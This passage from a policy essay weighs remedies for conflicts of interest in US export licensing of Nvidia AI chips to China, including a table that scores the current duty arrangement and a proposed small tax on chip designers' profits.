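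The Blackwell ban would do more than the 30-day review to keep money out of the decision, because a president can't sell permission that the law forbids him to give, even if Nvidia may be willing to pay for it. But if the ban's 18 months ran from a signing in December 2026, it would end around June 2028, more than six months before Trump leaves office.

### Publishing decisions and inspecting them

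The House committee released the chip licence records only once, because its members voted to. Congress could require BIS to publish each AI chip licensing decision after, say, six months, with the buyer, the number of chips, the departments' positions and the duty paid. Leaders would then have to defend any pattern that favoured revenue. Sellers would object that this reveals their customers and prices, and the delay would only partly fix that. Publication would also come too late to stop a shipment.

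Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal departments, can read files that the public cannot see. They are good at finding problems, as the Interior Department's inspector general showed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. They have more trouble getting anyone to act, because they can only recommend changes. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned about the FAA's staffing in 2015, two years before the agency certified the MAX. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. They are therefore a better check on BIS than on the White House.

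### How the chip arrangement measures up

| Remedy | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban fees tied to a licence | Partly met | BIS charges nothing, but customs collects 25% on the same sales |
| Charge for applications, never for approvals | Unmet | In practice, only sellers who expect a licence pay the duty |
| Send income to the treasury and guarantee the agency's budget | Partly met | The duty goes to the treasury, but BIS has no guaranteed budget |
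| Separate collection from review | Partly met | Customs collects, but the Commerce Secretary can grant exemptions |
| Keep payers out of talks over deadlines | Met | The duty buys no promise of speed, although Huang bargained over the rate |
| Forbid officials to count revenue | Unmet | No rule says so explicitly |
| Use checkers the seller cannot choose | Partly met | The laboratory may have no stake in the sale, but the exporter picks it |
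| Give Congress a chance to block sales | Unmet | The AI OVERWATCH Act is not yet law |
| Publish decisions and inspect them | Partly met | Congress released records once, and inspectors can examine BIS |

The arrangement does best on the rules that protect reviewers at BIS. The three remedies it does not meet are those that would most restrain a president who wanted the revenue.

### An arrangement that keeps some of the income

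Congress could replace the duty with a small tax on what American chip designers earn from AI chips everywhere. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October. If half of that were profit, a 1% tax on profits would raise about $538 million, close to the $600 million that the duty could have raised at most on that quarter's China sales. But only $12 million of the tax would come from those sales, so the government would lose $12 million by refusing them all, instead of up to $600 million.

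A tax on net income is also safer under the Export Clause. It would slightly increase the government's financial stake in the AI industry as a whole, but the ordinary 21% corporate tax already creates a much larger one.

The rest of the arrangement would use the remedies with the best evidence. BIS would charge a flat application fee, pass it to the treasury and receive several years' funding in advance. Officials would judge each sale without a revenue estimate. BIS would assign the testing laboratories and let them test chips in Taiwan unless it could give a security reason for bringing the chips to the United States. Congress would receive the departments' positions with each notice of a sale, and BIS would publish those positions later.

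Members of Congress might be tempted to raise the tax. At 10%, the government would lose $120 million a quarter by refusing the same China sales, so the law would need to keep the rate low.

The greater pressure would come from presidents. Trump could not present a 1% tax that Nvidia owed anyway as a victory, so he or a successor could ask for an investment or a block of shares instead, or impose another tariff. A law requiring the Commerce Department to cancel any licence granted in exchange for payment would give sellers a reason to refuse, as Nvidia did when it saw no legal basis for the 15%. But the department might not enforce that law against the president, because its secretary works for him.
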